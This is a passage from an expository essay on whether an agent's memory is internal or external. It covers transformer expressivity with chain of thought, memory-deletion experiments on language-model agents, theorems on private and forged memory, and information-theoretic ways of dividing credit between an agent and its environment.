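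*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that a fixed transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, cannot imitate every Turing machine if it calculates with finite precision. It also proves that an agent can if it combines such transformers with a memory module and simple tools. This appears to contradict Lewandowski and colleagues, but at least part of the disagreement is about where to draw the model's boundary. They treat the growing text as part of how the model generates its output, although most of a long text is outside the window at any moment and some other program has to hold it. The version of the theorem in *Neural Paging* (2026) explicitly assumes an external memory that grows with the input and a retrieval method that meets a stated condition.

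### How power grows with the number of written steps

A model can also use its own text as memory without ever filling its window. In chain of thought, it writes intermediate steps before it answers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds for idealised transformers whose window always covers the whole text. The answer depends on how the number of written tokens grows with the length $n$ of the input:

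| Tokens written before the answer | For an input of 1,000 symbols | What the transformer can do |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | less than some finite-state machines can |
| proportional to $\log n$ | about 10 | at most slightly more |
| proportional to $n$ | about 1,000 | imitate any finite-state machine, but solve nothing that needs more than about $n$ cells of tape |
| polynomial in $n$ | for example, 1,000,000 | exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time |

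(The second column leaves out constant factors, and the limits in the first two rows depend on widely believed conjectures.)

A transformer needs written steps because it processes its input through a fixed number of layers. A finite-state machine updates its state once for every symbol, so a long input requires more successive updates than the transformer has layers. If the transformer writes down the state after each symbol, it can work out the next state by reading the last one and the next symbol.

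A transformer can only add tokens, not erase them, so to imitate a Turing machine it records each change in a new token: the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. It adds up the moves to find where the head is, then looks for the most recent token that records a write there. Suppose the head writes a 1 and moves right, then writes a 0 and moves left. It is now back at the first cell, and the first token shows that this cell contains a 1.

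Merrill and Sabharwal also prove that a computer can imitate the transformer while keeping only the input, the tokens written so far and a small amount of working space. It can erase its other calculations after each token and redo them when needed. The amount of text therefore limits how much the transformer can remember about its earlier steps.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly finds that a number of steps proportional to the input's length is enough to imitate any finite-state machine. These results show what a transformer could do with some choice of weights but, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out, not that it can learn to use its steps well.

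Each token a model writes gives it another round of computing as well as a record. Looped transformers get extra rounds without writing text, by passing their data through the same layers repeatedly. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that they can do every deterministic computation that chain of thought can do in the same number of rounds. The gain in power therefore doesn't depend on the record being written text.

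### Whether the text is internal or external

A looped transformer keeps its intermediate results inside the network, so they are clearly internal. The steps a model writes out as text are harder to classify, because they are internal only if the agent includes the text as well as the network.

The literature uses both boundaries. *Computability of Agentic Systems* treats the text in the window as the machine's state when it proves that a language model is a finite-state machine. Schuurmans and colleagues treat the text as a memory that the model operates on. Neither choice is a mistake, but someone who combined the two conclusions without noticing the change of boundary could wrongly conclude that the same system is both finite-state and universal.

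The text in a model's context window can reasonably be counted as external, because someone could print it, switch off the computer and type it back in the next day, and a model with its random choices turned off would produce the same continuation. But the text is closer to internal memory in ease of access, since the model can use any token in the window without a separate retrieval step, whereas it needs a command to open a file. For agents that work on long tasks, the window and the files are separate stores, and an agent can lose one and keep the other.

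### What happens when agents lose their notes

Experiments can't test unlimited memory, but they can show what changes on ordinary tasks when researchers remove an agent's records. The agent often repeats itself, like the plant robot without its cup. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) studied two programs that use language models to fix software, and deleted different amounts of their earlier reasoning and tool output. In the eight settings where one program, Trae agent, did worst, between 33 and 100 of its runs got stuck in loops, compared with two to five when nothing was deleted.

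The timing of the deletion also mattered. When the researchers deleted a quarter of both the reasoning and the tool output, the other program, Mini-SWE-agent, solved 69 tasks if it could read the material first, and 31 if they deleted it immediately. The second figure does not measure forgetting, because the agent never saw the deleted output.

Removing a store can also make an agent worse than one that never had it. *AdaMEM* (2026) describes an agent that uses records of past successes to write a strategy for its current task. Without the records, it succeeded on 34.8% of the household tasks in the ALFWorld benchmark, while a simpler agent with no such memory succeeded on 45.2%. The first agent still wrote strategies, but they were often based on misunderstandings. The drop in its score therefore measures how much it depended on its store, which may be more than the store adds to a well-designed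 agent.

Erasing an agent's notes may do little harm if another store holds the same information. *PRO-LONG* (2026) tested game-playing agents that can write themselves notes. Wiping the workspace after every model call lowered performance by about four percentage points for an agent that relied on its notes, but made almost no difference for one that also had a log of everything that had happened.

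A full log helps an agent only if the agent can use it. *Beyond Semantic Organization* (2026) found that when an agent kept its raw history uncompressed, its success rate fell by about seven points on both shopping and travel-planning tasks, and it used roughly twice as many tokens. But compression can remove information the agent needs later. In *Context as an Environment* (2026), an agent that kept only summaries scored close to zero on questions that required exact values from its history. *HiMem* (2026) likewise found that removing detailed records of past conversations did more harm than removing the notes distilled from them.

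Deleting records can improve an agent's performance. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), deleting all of an agent's past reasoning raised its average score on 80 tasks from 0.63 to 0.72. Most of the gain came from security and web tasks, and the coding score hardly changed. Deleting a random 5% of the reasoning also raised the average, to 0.68, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from removing misleading reasoning.

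More capable models still seem to benefit from a store. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) tested agents built on two of OpenAI's 2026 models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The agents kept images and written procedures in files. With both models, they completed less of their tasks when they could not look back at stored images, which had helped them work out where they were and which way they were facing.

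## When the agent's own memory is part of the environment

Researchers who delete a language model's notes treat its memory as a part of the environment that they can change. In the agent-environment loop, the environment can affect internal memory only through the observation $o_t$, because the equation $s_{t+1} = \text{remember}(s_t, o_t)$ does not contain the environment's state $e_t$. Real memory chips and brains can also be changed directly.

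Two pieces of theory make opposite idealised assumptions about an agent's memory. In one, the agent has a perfect record of its past and scratch paper that nothing else can see. In the other, the environment can rewrite everything the agent remembers.

### Scratch paper that nobody else can see

In *Private memory confers no advantage*, Alexander defines environments and agents in terms of a history $h$, the list of every observation and action so far. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation after $h$, and an agent without private memory is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action. An agent with private memory also writes a note at every step. Its choices can depend on all its earlier notes, but the environment's rule never takes them as input.

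Two agents are equivalent if, in every environment, each history has the same probability with both. Alexander proves that every agent with private memory has an equivalent agent without it. These two agents also earn the same expected total reward in every environment where that total is defined.

This is easy to see if the agent writes its notes by a fixed rule. An agent that remembers everything it has seen and done can rerun the rule and work out what the notes would have been. The harder case is an agent that chooses its notes at random. Alexander's replacement agent then takes action $a$ with probability

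$$\pi'(a \mid h) = \frac{P^\pi(h \text{ followed by } a)}{P^\pi(h)}$$

where $P^\pi(h)$ is the probability that the original agent takes the actions in $h$ when it gets the observations in $h$. If that probability is zero, the replacement takes some fixed default action.

For example, suppose a robot patrols a building with many identical junctions. At the first junction it tosses a coin and privately writes "left" or "right" on a piece of paper, and at every junction it follows the note with probability 90%. Someone who can't see the note should expect a left turn with probability 50% at first. After one left turn the probability is 0.41/0.5, or 82%, and after two it is 0.365/0.41, or about 89%. A robot with no paper can turn left with these same probabilities, and nobody watching could tell the two robots apart, because the note affects the world only through the robot's actions, which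 are all in the history.

The replacement can be very slow, because it has to add up the probabilities of every sequence of notes the original might have written. With two possible notes per step, there are about a billion sequences after 30 steps. If there are infinitely many possible notes, the sums have infinitely many terms.

If the original agent uses only its latest note, as many do, the replacement can go through the history once, updating the probability of each possible note, so the work grows only in proportion to the history's length. But it has no private memory to store these probabilities between steps, so it has to start again from the first observation every time. Alexander accepts that private memory can make an agent faster and easier to build.

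### Where the theorem stops

The theorem requires the agent to see its whole history. Suppose the plant robot's record holds only its last ten observations and actions, and the robot passes the plant every 20 steps. The record looks the same on both visits, so a robot without notes must water the plant with the same probability each time. One private bit would let it water the plant exactly once. Alexander's formula gives a watering probability of 1 after the first history and 0 after the second, but a robot with the short record can't tell which history it has had.

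A full history is also a very large memory. If each observation and each action takes one bit, the agent has two million bits after a million steps. It could report the perfect squares without any notes, by counting the entries. So the theorem shows that notes add no new behaviour to an agent whose memory is complete and unlimited, but it gives no reason to think that a finite-state agent can do without them.

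Alexander also excludes environments that can simulate the agent. Such an environment can run the agent's program and respond to what the agent *would* do, whereas an ordinary environment responds only to what it does. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two agents that always press button A. The second agent would press B if its record showed that it had pressed B before, but it never has, so the two are equivalent in every ordinary environment. An environment that can simulate them could run each agent on a made-up record with a B in it and give a reward of 1 if the agent would press A. The first agent would get 1 and the second would get nothing.

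Alexander's replacement agent has the same weakness. It takes its default action when given an impossible history. The original agent might act differently, so an environment that tests the agent on such a history can distinguish the two.

This exclusion matters outside thought experiments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that an agent's environment may contain other agents with a similar policy. If two robots in an office run the same program, each is part of the other's environment, so each robot's environment computes what that robot would do in situations it has never been in.

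Alexander mentions that the human hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, is also part of the environment, so it can be observed or modified from outside.

### An agent that cannot trust its records

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, start from that fact. They study universal agents, which have unlimited computing power and weigh up every computable environment consistent with what they remember. But at each step, the environment now supplies the agent's entire memory:

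$$m_{t+1} = o_t$$

The memory $m$ is supposed to be a list of past observations and actions. It is true if it has one entry for every step so far and each new version only adds to the previous one, and counterfeit otherwise. The agent's program cannot be modified, and at first the agent assumes its memories are true, as people usually do. Orseau and Ring's examples of human memory modification include amnesia after a car accident and false memories from hypnosis or suggestion.

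An agent that follows a fixed rule can sometimes prove that its memory is false. It works out what it would have done after each recorded observation and compares this with the recorded action. The plant robot's rule is to water the plant when it sees an upright cup, so if its log shows that it saw one and drove on, somebody has changed the log.

Alexander and colleagues built the same check into an agent for a different purpose. If the record contains an action the agent would not have taken, the agent repeats one fixed action from then on. In an ordinary environment the check doesn't affect the agent's behaviour, because the record is always genuine. But it would be a poor defence against forgery, since anyone who could alter one entry could make the agent repeat that fixed action forever.

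Careful tampering can also pass the check. Suppose that after every ten steps, the environment erases the last five from the agent's memory and changes the final observation that remains. After 1,000 steps, it has altered the memory about 100 times, and the agent remembers only about 500 steps. The agent finds nothing wrong because every recorded action is one it would have taken. But the environment has received the agent's responses to hundreds of situations that the agent doesn't remember.

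A clock that nobody can tamper with would expose the missing steps. The environment then has to forge a memory of the right length, and whether it can keep doing so depends on what the agent is trying to achieve:

| Agent | What it tries to maximise | Forgeries that can pass both checks |
|---|---|---|
| prediction-seeking | correct predictions of the next observation | unlimited |
| reinforcement-learning | reward | unlimited |
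| knowledge-seeking | what it learns about which environment it is in | a finite number |

The prediction-seeking agent is easy to fool because its actions eventually become predictable in simple environments, such as one that always shows it 0 or one that always shows it 1. Another environment can then switch the agent's memory back and forth between a long history of 0s and a long history of 1s, filling in the actions the agent would have taken. A reinforcement-learning agent has the same problem because in some environments it stops exploring. Making it explore more doesn't help if the environment can predict when it will go back to collecting rewards.

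The knowledge-seeking agent is different because it keeps testing things, so no environment can always predict its next action. If one could, a second environment could respond in the same way to the predicted action and differently to all the others. The agent would then never find out which of the two it was in, but earlier work shows that it eventually does.

Orseau and Ring argue for these three results but don't fully prove them. They note that the last argument has a gap, because an environment might turn a genuine memory into a false one by some simple transformation, without predicting anything. A bigger limitation is that the knowledge-seeking agent is unpredictable partly because no computer could run it. Any agent that someone could build with a fixed rule has a program, and an environment with a copy of that program and enough computing power could use it to fill in the actions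 the agent would have taken after any invented observations.

### Acting at random

An agent can avoid being predictable by choosing at random. Orseau and Ring describe an environment that gives the agent the same memory after each of its first two actions. From the third step on, it pays a reward of 1 whenever the agent does something different from its second action, and otherwise restores that same memory. An agent with a fixed rule always responds to the same memory in the same way, like the plant robot without its cup, so it never earns anything. With ten actions to choose from, an agent that picks at random earns a reward 90% of the time. (The paper gives the average as one divided by the number of actions, which is right only if there are two.)

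But random choices make forgery harder to detect, because the agent cannot show that a record is false by working out what it would have done. Orseau and Ring leave open how such an agent could check its memory.

Orseau and Ring also consider an agent that knows its memory may be false. This agent doesn't know how many steps have passed, so it has to consider every environment and every moment that could have produced the memory it has now. It gives more weight to an environment that is simple, and to one that produces that memory early or often. The agent's past actions matter too, but to work out what it probably did, it would need to know its past memories, which are also in doubt. Orseau and Ring therefore treat every possible sequence of past actions as equally likely. They suspect there may be no perfect way to assign these probabilities.

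### A small safe memory that protects a large one

In practice, some of an agent's memory is usually safer than the rest. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard replies to Orseau and Ring that an agent could use a small secure memory to protect a large vulnerable one. The secure part holds a key for computing authentication codes, short strings that depend on both the key and the data. If someone changes the data without knowing the key, the code will almost certainly stop matching. A 128-bit key could protect gigabytes of records this way.

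A forger could still replace the whole store with an older version and its matching code. To detect this, the agent also needs to keep the latest code, or a count of its updates, in the secure memory. Either one serves the same purpose as the tamper-proof clock. The agent must also be able to write to its own memory, which Orseau and Ring point out is not possible in every environment.

Here a few hundred private bits make a big difference, even though Alexander proved that private memory adds nothing. The results are consistent because the agent in Alexander's proof always sees a true history. When something can alter an agent's history, even a few bits that are safe from alteration are valuable, and Hibbard expects the agent to take steps to protect them.

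Recent robot experiments show both the danger of altered memory and the benefit of protecting it. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, tested robot controllers that store a record of earlier images and actions. When they replaced this record partway through a task, the robot headed for the place the new record indicated. In another experiment, they wiped the record and let the robot continue for a while. Restoring a single 4,096-byte component then recovered 38.9 percentage points of the success rate lost on a block-swapping task.

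### An agent that the world computes

In *Memory Issues*, the agent's memory is part of the environment, but its program runs outside, where the environment can't change it. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes this protection in two stages. In the first, the environment can rewrite the agent's program as well as its memory, but an outside computer still runs the program. This is already enough to prevent any agent from doing well in every environment, because for each agent there is an environment that detects its program, gives it no reward, and rewards every other agent.

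In the second stage there is no outside computer, and the environment runs the agent too. Let $\pi_t$ be all the bits that make up the agent at time $t$, both program and memory. The value of its history so far is

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

$\pi_{<t}$ is the list of the agent's earlier conditions, and $\pi_{1:t}$ is the same list with the latest one added. $\rho$ is the probability that the world turns the agent into $\pi_t$ next. The function $u$ scores the result from 0 to 1, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight given to that moment. The value is an average over everything the agent might become next, counting both the score at that moment and the value of what follows. The best agent is the starting string $\pi_1$ with the highest value among those within a set length.

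The formula has no separate symbols for actions and observations, since both are changes in the same world. In one of Orseau and Ring's examples, the agent is a patch of cells in the Game of Life, and it scores 1 at each step that a pattern they call its "heart" survives. Suppose a bare heart has a 90% chance of surviving each step, and one with a protective border has a 99% chance. If the weights for the coming steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the value is about 0.82 without the border and 0.98 with it. The agent with the border is better, provided the heart and border together fit within the length limit.

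Orseau and Ring also picture the environment as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The machine uses this tape like any other. After the first step, the agent may drift or spread, and $\pi_t$ may be just a window onto the part of the world that the score depends on.

The formula applies to almost any world, so it predicts very little about ours. Hibbard objects that it gives no way to calculate $\rho$, and Orseau and Ring admit that they lack insight into it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, think the framework captures all the problems of embedded agents but doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. The framework is relevant to the question of where memory is mainly because it is a consistent model that does not distinguish internal bits from external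 ones.

### The chip and the cup

If the world can alter internal memory, the agent's half of the loop needs another term:

$$s_{t+1} = \text{remember}(s_t, o_t, e_t)$$

The contents of the plant robot's chip now depend on both the robot and the rest of the world, as the position of its cup always did. They differ in how much the rest of the world affects them. With the cleaner who sets the cup upright one time in ten, the cup carries about 0.76 bits. A chip with a one in a million chance of the same error carries about 0.99999 bits. The chip is much more reliable than the cup, but both are on the same scale.

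External objects can also be more secure, more durable or faster to read than an agent's internal memory. A chip that accepts updates over the office network may be easier to tamper with than a cup in a locked cabinet that only the robot can open. A notch in a steel beam will outlast the contents of a chip that are lost when the battery runs down. A robot can also glance at a cup faster than it can search a large, badly organised file on its own disk.

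Of these differences, protection comes closest to what people mean by "internal". An agent can take even a slow memory for granted, as Inga's friend Lucy does. But if anyone passing by can change a record, the agent has to treat it as evidence about the past and weigh it against other evidence. Orseau and Ring say that intelligent agents last in our universe partly because of "our protective skulls".

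### Whether the boundary marks something more

Treating an agent's memory as part of its environment could make memory sound like mere storage. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that an agent's memory is state that we interpret as part of its continuing identity, including its beliefs, experience, commitments and goals. On this view, a promise that a robot has made is part of its identity in a way that the position of a cup is not.

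There is a real distinction between memories that are part of a robot's identity and those that aren't, but it doesn't depend on whether they are stored inside the robot's casing. A promise on a card in the robot's tray could be part of its identity, while a temporary file on its chip might not be. The same work asks whether an agent is still the same agent if its memory moves to new hardware, which would hardly be a question if location settled the matter. It also holds that an agent should treat a memory differently depending on whether it comes from direct observation or from an untrusted agent, so even some memories inside the agent's boundary need checking.

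An internal memory can also fail to guide the agent well. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a robot had to return a block to the tray it came from, but nothing in view showed which tray that was. The researchers compared how the robot acted in the same present situation after two different pasts. Changing the past changed the robot's action in all 64 pairs they tested, but the robot reliably chose the right tray for both pasts in only 20 pairs.

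Lewandowski and colleagues describe agents made of cells, which provide a stronger objection because their boundary depends on how the world works, not on anyone's interpretation. A region's inputs either coincide with the surrounding cells that affect it or they don't, which looks like a difference in kind.

But the condition requires that nothing reach the internal state except through the inputs, which amounts to perfect protection. It also depends on how far ahead we look. In the Game of Life, a cell's eight neighbours are enough for one step, but for two steps we need the 24 cells around it. The boundary can include a cup as well as a chip. If only the robot can reach the cup, and nothing else can disturb either of them, the two together can meet the condition. Real casings and cabinets only approximate it, because heat, radiation and people with tools can get through.

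Another reason to think that something must stay inside is that an agent needs a rule for checking its records. Orseau and Ring's agents could detect some forgeries only because their programs were safe. If the environment can change the program too, the agent can't work out what it would have done in the past, because it may have had a different program then. Some part of the agent therefore has to be better protected than the records it checks. For the plant robot, that part could be a sealed chip in its chassis or a computer in a locked room down the hall.

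## Dividing the credit between agent and environment

Objects outside an agent can add to its memory, but counting everything they add as the agent's own ability leads to absurd results. Suppose a chess computer shows its next move on a screen, and a robot arm beside it only makes the move shown. Together they can beat a grandmaster. If the arm gets credit for everything the two can do together, then it and any other machine that can copy moves from a screen count as some of the strongest chess players in the world.

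The two do play that well together. The mistake is to credit the arm alone with their ability. But many people would readily say that the robot with the pile of stones can count, even though it can't count without them. We want a rule that credits the robot with counting without also crediting the arm with playing chess.

### What to count

We could count only what the agent wrote itself, or only passive storage (objects that stay as the agent left them). Or we could choose a fixed reference environment, such as an empty room with plenty of blank paper, and credit the agent only with what it can do there.

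| Object | Did the agent write it? | Is it passive? | Could the agent do as well with blank paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| pile of stones | yes | yes | yes, if it can write |
| signpost | no | yes | no |
| calculator showing 391 after the agent typed 17 × 23 | only the 17 and the 23 | no | only if it can multiply on paper |

Counting only what the agent wrote seems to give the right answers here, but the arm could easily get round this rule by copying each move from the screen onto a notepad and playing from the notepad. Everything it acted on would then be its own writing. The rule also excludes the maps that the ePucks wrote for larger robots, although those maps record real journeys.

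Passive objects can hold the results of someone else's thinking. A printed table of the best move for every position in noughts and crosses never changes, yet an agent that uses it doesn't need to work out its moves. Objects can also do some of the work through ordinary physics, which Donald, Jennings and Rus (1997), in *Information Invariants for Distributed Manipulation*, call "mechanical computation". For example, a robot can sort gravel by size by shaking it in a sieve, without measuring the stones.

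The reference environment works best for the arm, because an arm that only copies from a screen can do nothing with blank paper. Computer scientists do something similar when they start a Turing machine on a tape that is blank except for its input. But how much credit an agent gets depends on what we put in the room. If the robot with the stones has a gripper that can't hold a pen, it gets no credit for counting in a room with paper, but full credit in a room with loose stones. We can still say that the robot can count, provided we add that it needs stones.

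None of these rules divides a success into shares. The plant robot fails without the cup, and the cup is useless without the robot's rule, so whichever we add last seems to produce the whole success. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing joint gains, averages over both orders and gives each half the credit. It also splits the credit equally between the arm and the chess computer, so it does little to answer the objection.

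### Following information through the world

It is easier to say where a memory is than whose ability it supports, because we can trace the information. Take the loop between agent and environment, and draw an arrow from each part to whatever it directly affects. For an agent with no internal memory, the diagram is

$$e_t \to o_t \to a_t \to e_{t+1}$$

with another arrow straight from $e_t$ to $e_{t+1}$, because the environment also changes by itself. Every path from the past to the future passes through the present environment. If we know $e_t$ completely, learning about the past cannot improve our predictions:

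$$I(\text{past}; \text{future} \mid e_t) = 0$$

An agent with internal memory adds a second chain of arrows, from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$. The past can now affect the future without leaving a trace in the environment, so it becomes irrelevant to our predictions only once we know both $s_t$ and $e_t$. We can predict whether the plant robot will water the plant by looking only at the robot's surroundings. If it kept the record on an internal chip, we would have to read the chip too.

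An agent can write to external memory and read from it through ordinary actions, such as switching on a lamp and later going to look at it. But something must connect what the agent reads with what it does next. Suppose a robot must ring a bell if the lamps in two rooms match, and it can see only one lamp at a time. After seeing the first lamp, it needs one bit of internal memory to store whether that lamp was on until it reaches the second.

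The robot wouldn't need that bit if it had an action that reads and acts in a single step, such as "if this lamp is on, switch the other one". The other lamp would then be off if the two originally matched and on if they didn't, so the robot could go to it and ring the bell if it was off.

### A lamp that sometimes changes

The diagram shows which way information can travel but not how much arrives. Suppose a robot tosses a fair coin, switches a lamp on for heads or off for tails, and forgets the result. During the night, a faulty switch changes the lamp with probability 0.1. Before the robot looks at the lamp in the morning, it has one bit of uncertainty about the toss. Afterwards, it still has a 10% chance of being wrong, which leaves an uncertainty of

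$$H(0.1) = -0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

The information that survives is the difference:

$$I(\text{toss}; \text{lamp}) = 1 - H(0.1) \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

The lamp is right nine times out of ten but carries only about half a bit. That is less than the 0.76 bits the cup carried when a cleaner set it upright one time in ten. An upside-down cup was still completely reliable, whereas the lamp can be wrong whether it is on or off.

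After a second night, the lamp is wrong with probability 0.18 and carries about 0.32 bits. If the robot records the toss with three lamps, and each changes independently, they together carry about 0.86 bits after one night. A more predictable toss leaves less to find out, so if the coin landed heads nine times out of ten, a single lamp would carry only 0.21 bits after one night.

We can apply the same measure to the calculator and the signpost. Suppose the agent picks a digit from 0 to 9 at random and types it into a calculator that shows its square. The display can show any of ten numbers, so it carries 3.3 bits about the digit, as much as a scrap of paper with the digit on it. If the calculator shows only whether the digit is prime, it carries 0.97 bits. By the data-processing inequality, no processing can increase the information about what the agent put in. A signpost that was there before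 the agent carries no information about the agent's past, however useful its directions are.

So information flow measures memory but not computing. Any record the chess computer holds of the arm's moves would count, but its skill at chess would not. The opening objection is therefore a much bigger problem for claims about computational power than for claims about memory.

### Storing information in one's own position

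An object's state can match an agent's past even if the agent wrote nothing to it. For example, a lamp on a timer might come on every evening just as a robot starts its shift. Klyubin and colleagues avoided this problem by "injecting" information. They set an agent's initial internal state at random, independently of everything else, so any later trace of that state must have come from the agent.

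Their agent moved around an endless grid with a signal source at the centre. It could sense only which of the four neighbouring cells had the strongest signal. Its controller had 2 to 13 states. At step 15, they erased the agent's memory by putting the controller in state 1, and at step 30 they measured how much information the memory held about its starting state.

They used an evolutionary search to find good controllers, keeping the best ones in each of 1,000 generations and randomly changing copies of them. The search found controllers that recovered information they had lost, although the agent could not change anything on the grid. The agent had stored the information in its own position. For example, it could walk north to store a 1 and south to store a 0. After the erasure, the strongest signal would be to the south if the bit was a 1 and to the north if it was a 0, so the signal's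 direction would reveal the bit.

The task was harder for the real controllers than this suggests, because they had to follow one fixed rule throughout, had no clock to show when the erasure had happened, and had a sensor that pointed in a random direction at the source. Klyubin and colleagues compare the trick to sleeping in a particular room as a reminder, then using the room one wakes up in to decide what to do that morning.

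In a second experiment, one agent had to pass information to another by pushing a box. After 15 steps, the researchers removed the sender and put the receiver at the source. Neither agent had a sensor for boxes, but the box gave off the same kind of signal as the source, so moving it changed what the receiver sensed. Nearly all the evolved senders used the same code, either leaving the box at the centre or pushing it north, east, south or west. Those five outcomes alone could carry up to 2.3 bits.

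At most one bit got through when the sender started at a random cell in an 11 × 11 square. More got through when it always started at the source. This may be partly because a sender that starts in a corner needs about 10 of its 15 steps to reach the box.

The receiver sometimes also picked up information about where the sender had started, though the researchers had not selected for this. Klyubin and colleagues point out that an agent's activity usually leaves traces that others might exploit. A rule that counts only what an agent meant to write would exclude these traces, even though they also carry information about the past.

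### Records that neither side holds alone

Since information flow tells us how much is in each place, we might hope to use it to divide an agent's effective memory into an internal share and an external one. For a coin toss $X$, an internal state $S$ and an environment $E$, the chain rule gives

$$I(X; S, E) = I(X; E) + I(X; S \mid E)$$

The first term on the right is what the environment carries, and the second is what the internal state adds to it. This looks like a division of credit, but it works only in simple cases. Here are four ways for a robot to record a toss, ignoring faulty switches:

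| Record | Bits on the chip alone | Bits in the lamp alone | Bits in both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| on the chip | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| in the lamp | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| the same record in both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| in code | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For the coded record, the robot already has a random secret bit on its chip. If the bit is 0, the robot switches the lamp on for heads and off for tails, and if the bit is 1, it does the opposite. Someone who sees only the lamp learns nothing about the toss, because the lamp is equally likely to be on after heads or tails. The chip has no information about the toss either. But the robot can work out the toss exactly from the lamp and the bit together.

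When the lamp and the chip hold the same record, the chain rule assigns the whole bit to whichever we count first and nothing to the other. With the coded record, each seems to contribute nothing until we add the other. The total is one bit in every row, but it doesn't determine how much of that bit belongs to the robot.

### What one robot needs to match another

We could compare two robots and list what we would have to add to one to match the other, instead of dividing the credit for one robot's performance. Donald (1995) develops this approach in *On Information Invariants in Robotics*, comparing robots by their internal state, the communication between them, the state they record in the environment, their sensors and their computation. Donald and colleagues later added to this list the information that the physics of the task provides.

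Roughly, a system A reduces to a system B if we can rearrange B's parts, with a little rewiring, so that they do what A does. The rearranged system must not need more careful installation than A, or a data path that carries more bits than the widest one in A. The parts are treated as black boxes. Donald and colleagues compare them to oracles, which in the theory of computation are imaginary devices that answer a certain kind of question in a single step, by unspecified means.

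Their main example has two real robots, Tommy and Lily, pushing a large box in a straight line. If they push off-centre, the box starts to turn, and they must shift along its face to correct this. In one version of the task, they detect the turn by comparing how far each has moved. One robot sends its distance to the other, which replies with the direction of the turn. If distances can take 1,024 values, each exchange uses 10 bits for the distance and 2 for the reply.

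In another version, the robots send each other nothing. Each uses its bump sensors to measure the angle $\theta$ between the direction of pushing and a line at right angles to the face of the box. If the robots are a distance $2r$ apart and one is ahead of the other by $E$, then

$$2r\tan\theta = E$$

If the robots are 1 metre apart and one is 10 cm ahead, the angle is about 5.7 degrees. The angle grows with the lead, so the robots can steer by it without knowing how far apart they are. Each has to remember only the starting angle. Donald and colleagues describe the box's face as an external register that both robots can read and write instead of exchanging messages.

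They then state the exchange exactly. Turning the first system into the second requires removing the equipment that measures distance from both robots and adding a sensor for the angle of the box. We can compare the counting robots in the same way. To match a robot that uses 11 internal bits to count leads of up to 1,000, the robot with one bit needs a gripper, 1,000 stones, and a sensor that can tell none, one and several apart. To match a real chess-playing robot, the arm needs a chess computer and a screen, so we can compare the two without deciding how much of the chess belongs to the arm.

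The comparison also applies to the signpost. Donald and colleagues count installing a device in the right place as calibration, which adds information. Someone who points a sign down one of four equally likely roads adds two bits to the environment. The researchers note that the surroundings of industrial robots contain a lot of this information, much of it implicit and hard to measure.

But the method doesn't measure the knowledge inside a black box. Donald and colleagues imagine a sensor that outputs one bit, indicating whether there is a grandmother in a scene. The output is tiny, but the sensor must contain a lot of knowledge about what grandmothers look like. They therefore measure complexity relative to the parts. They also say they are still exploring how generally a task's physics can replace communication.

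### Moving the boundary

These comparisons all depend on what counts as part of the agent. Klyubin and colleagues treat an agent's position as part of the environment, so a bit stored by walking north is external. If the agent were the whole robot, that bit would be internal, and so would the direction Toast's cook faces. *A mathematical characterization of minimally sufficient robot brains* also treats the robot's body as external, and looks for the weakest internal system that is enough for a task. How weak that system can be depends on what the body already does.

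Abel and colleagues argue that any claim that something is an agent depends on four choices: where to draw its boundary, which variables to use in deciding where its actions come from, what counts as having a goal, and what counts as adapting. They call a set of these choices a reference frame. For example, a thermostat stuck at 20°C could count as having the goal of setting the room to 20°C. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different observations adapts if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change. They say that their argument is philosophical and still lacks a formal proof.

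In physics, a train's speed depends on the reference frame, but whether it hits another train doesn't. Similarly, even if Abel and colleagues are right that every judgement about agency depends on a frame, some claims about what agents and their surroundings do may be the same in every frame.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, make a similar distinction. They treat the joint behaviour of the agent and environment as physical and testable, but the agent's goals and beliefs as an observer's interpretation. To specify a goal, the observer picks a "good set" of states of the combined system. The agent counts as a good regulator if the good set contains a group of states that the system never leaves once inside.

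According to their theorem, an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates as it senses things. The theorem covers deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, and the beliefs can be trivial.

Suppose the plant robot's good set contains every condition in which nobody has watered the plant twice. Two conditions form a group that the system never leaves: the cup is upright and the plant is dry, or the cup is upside down and the robot has watered the plant once. If the agent includes the cup, an observer can say that it believes the plant is dry when the cup is upright, and that this belief changes when the cup turns over. If the agent is only the controller, it has one internal state and so one unchanging belief, that one of the two conditions holds. The robot's behavior is the same under both descriptions.

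Behaviour alone does little to narrow down these interpretations. *Formalising the intentional stance* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves that for any deterministic behaviour, an observer can invent a goal and an environment for which that behaviour is the only optimal one. One way is to imagine an environment in which any other action immediately makes success impossible. The chess-playing arm acts optimally for an agent that believes the screen always shows the best move, and this belief requires no knowledge of chess.

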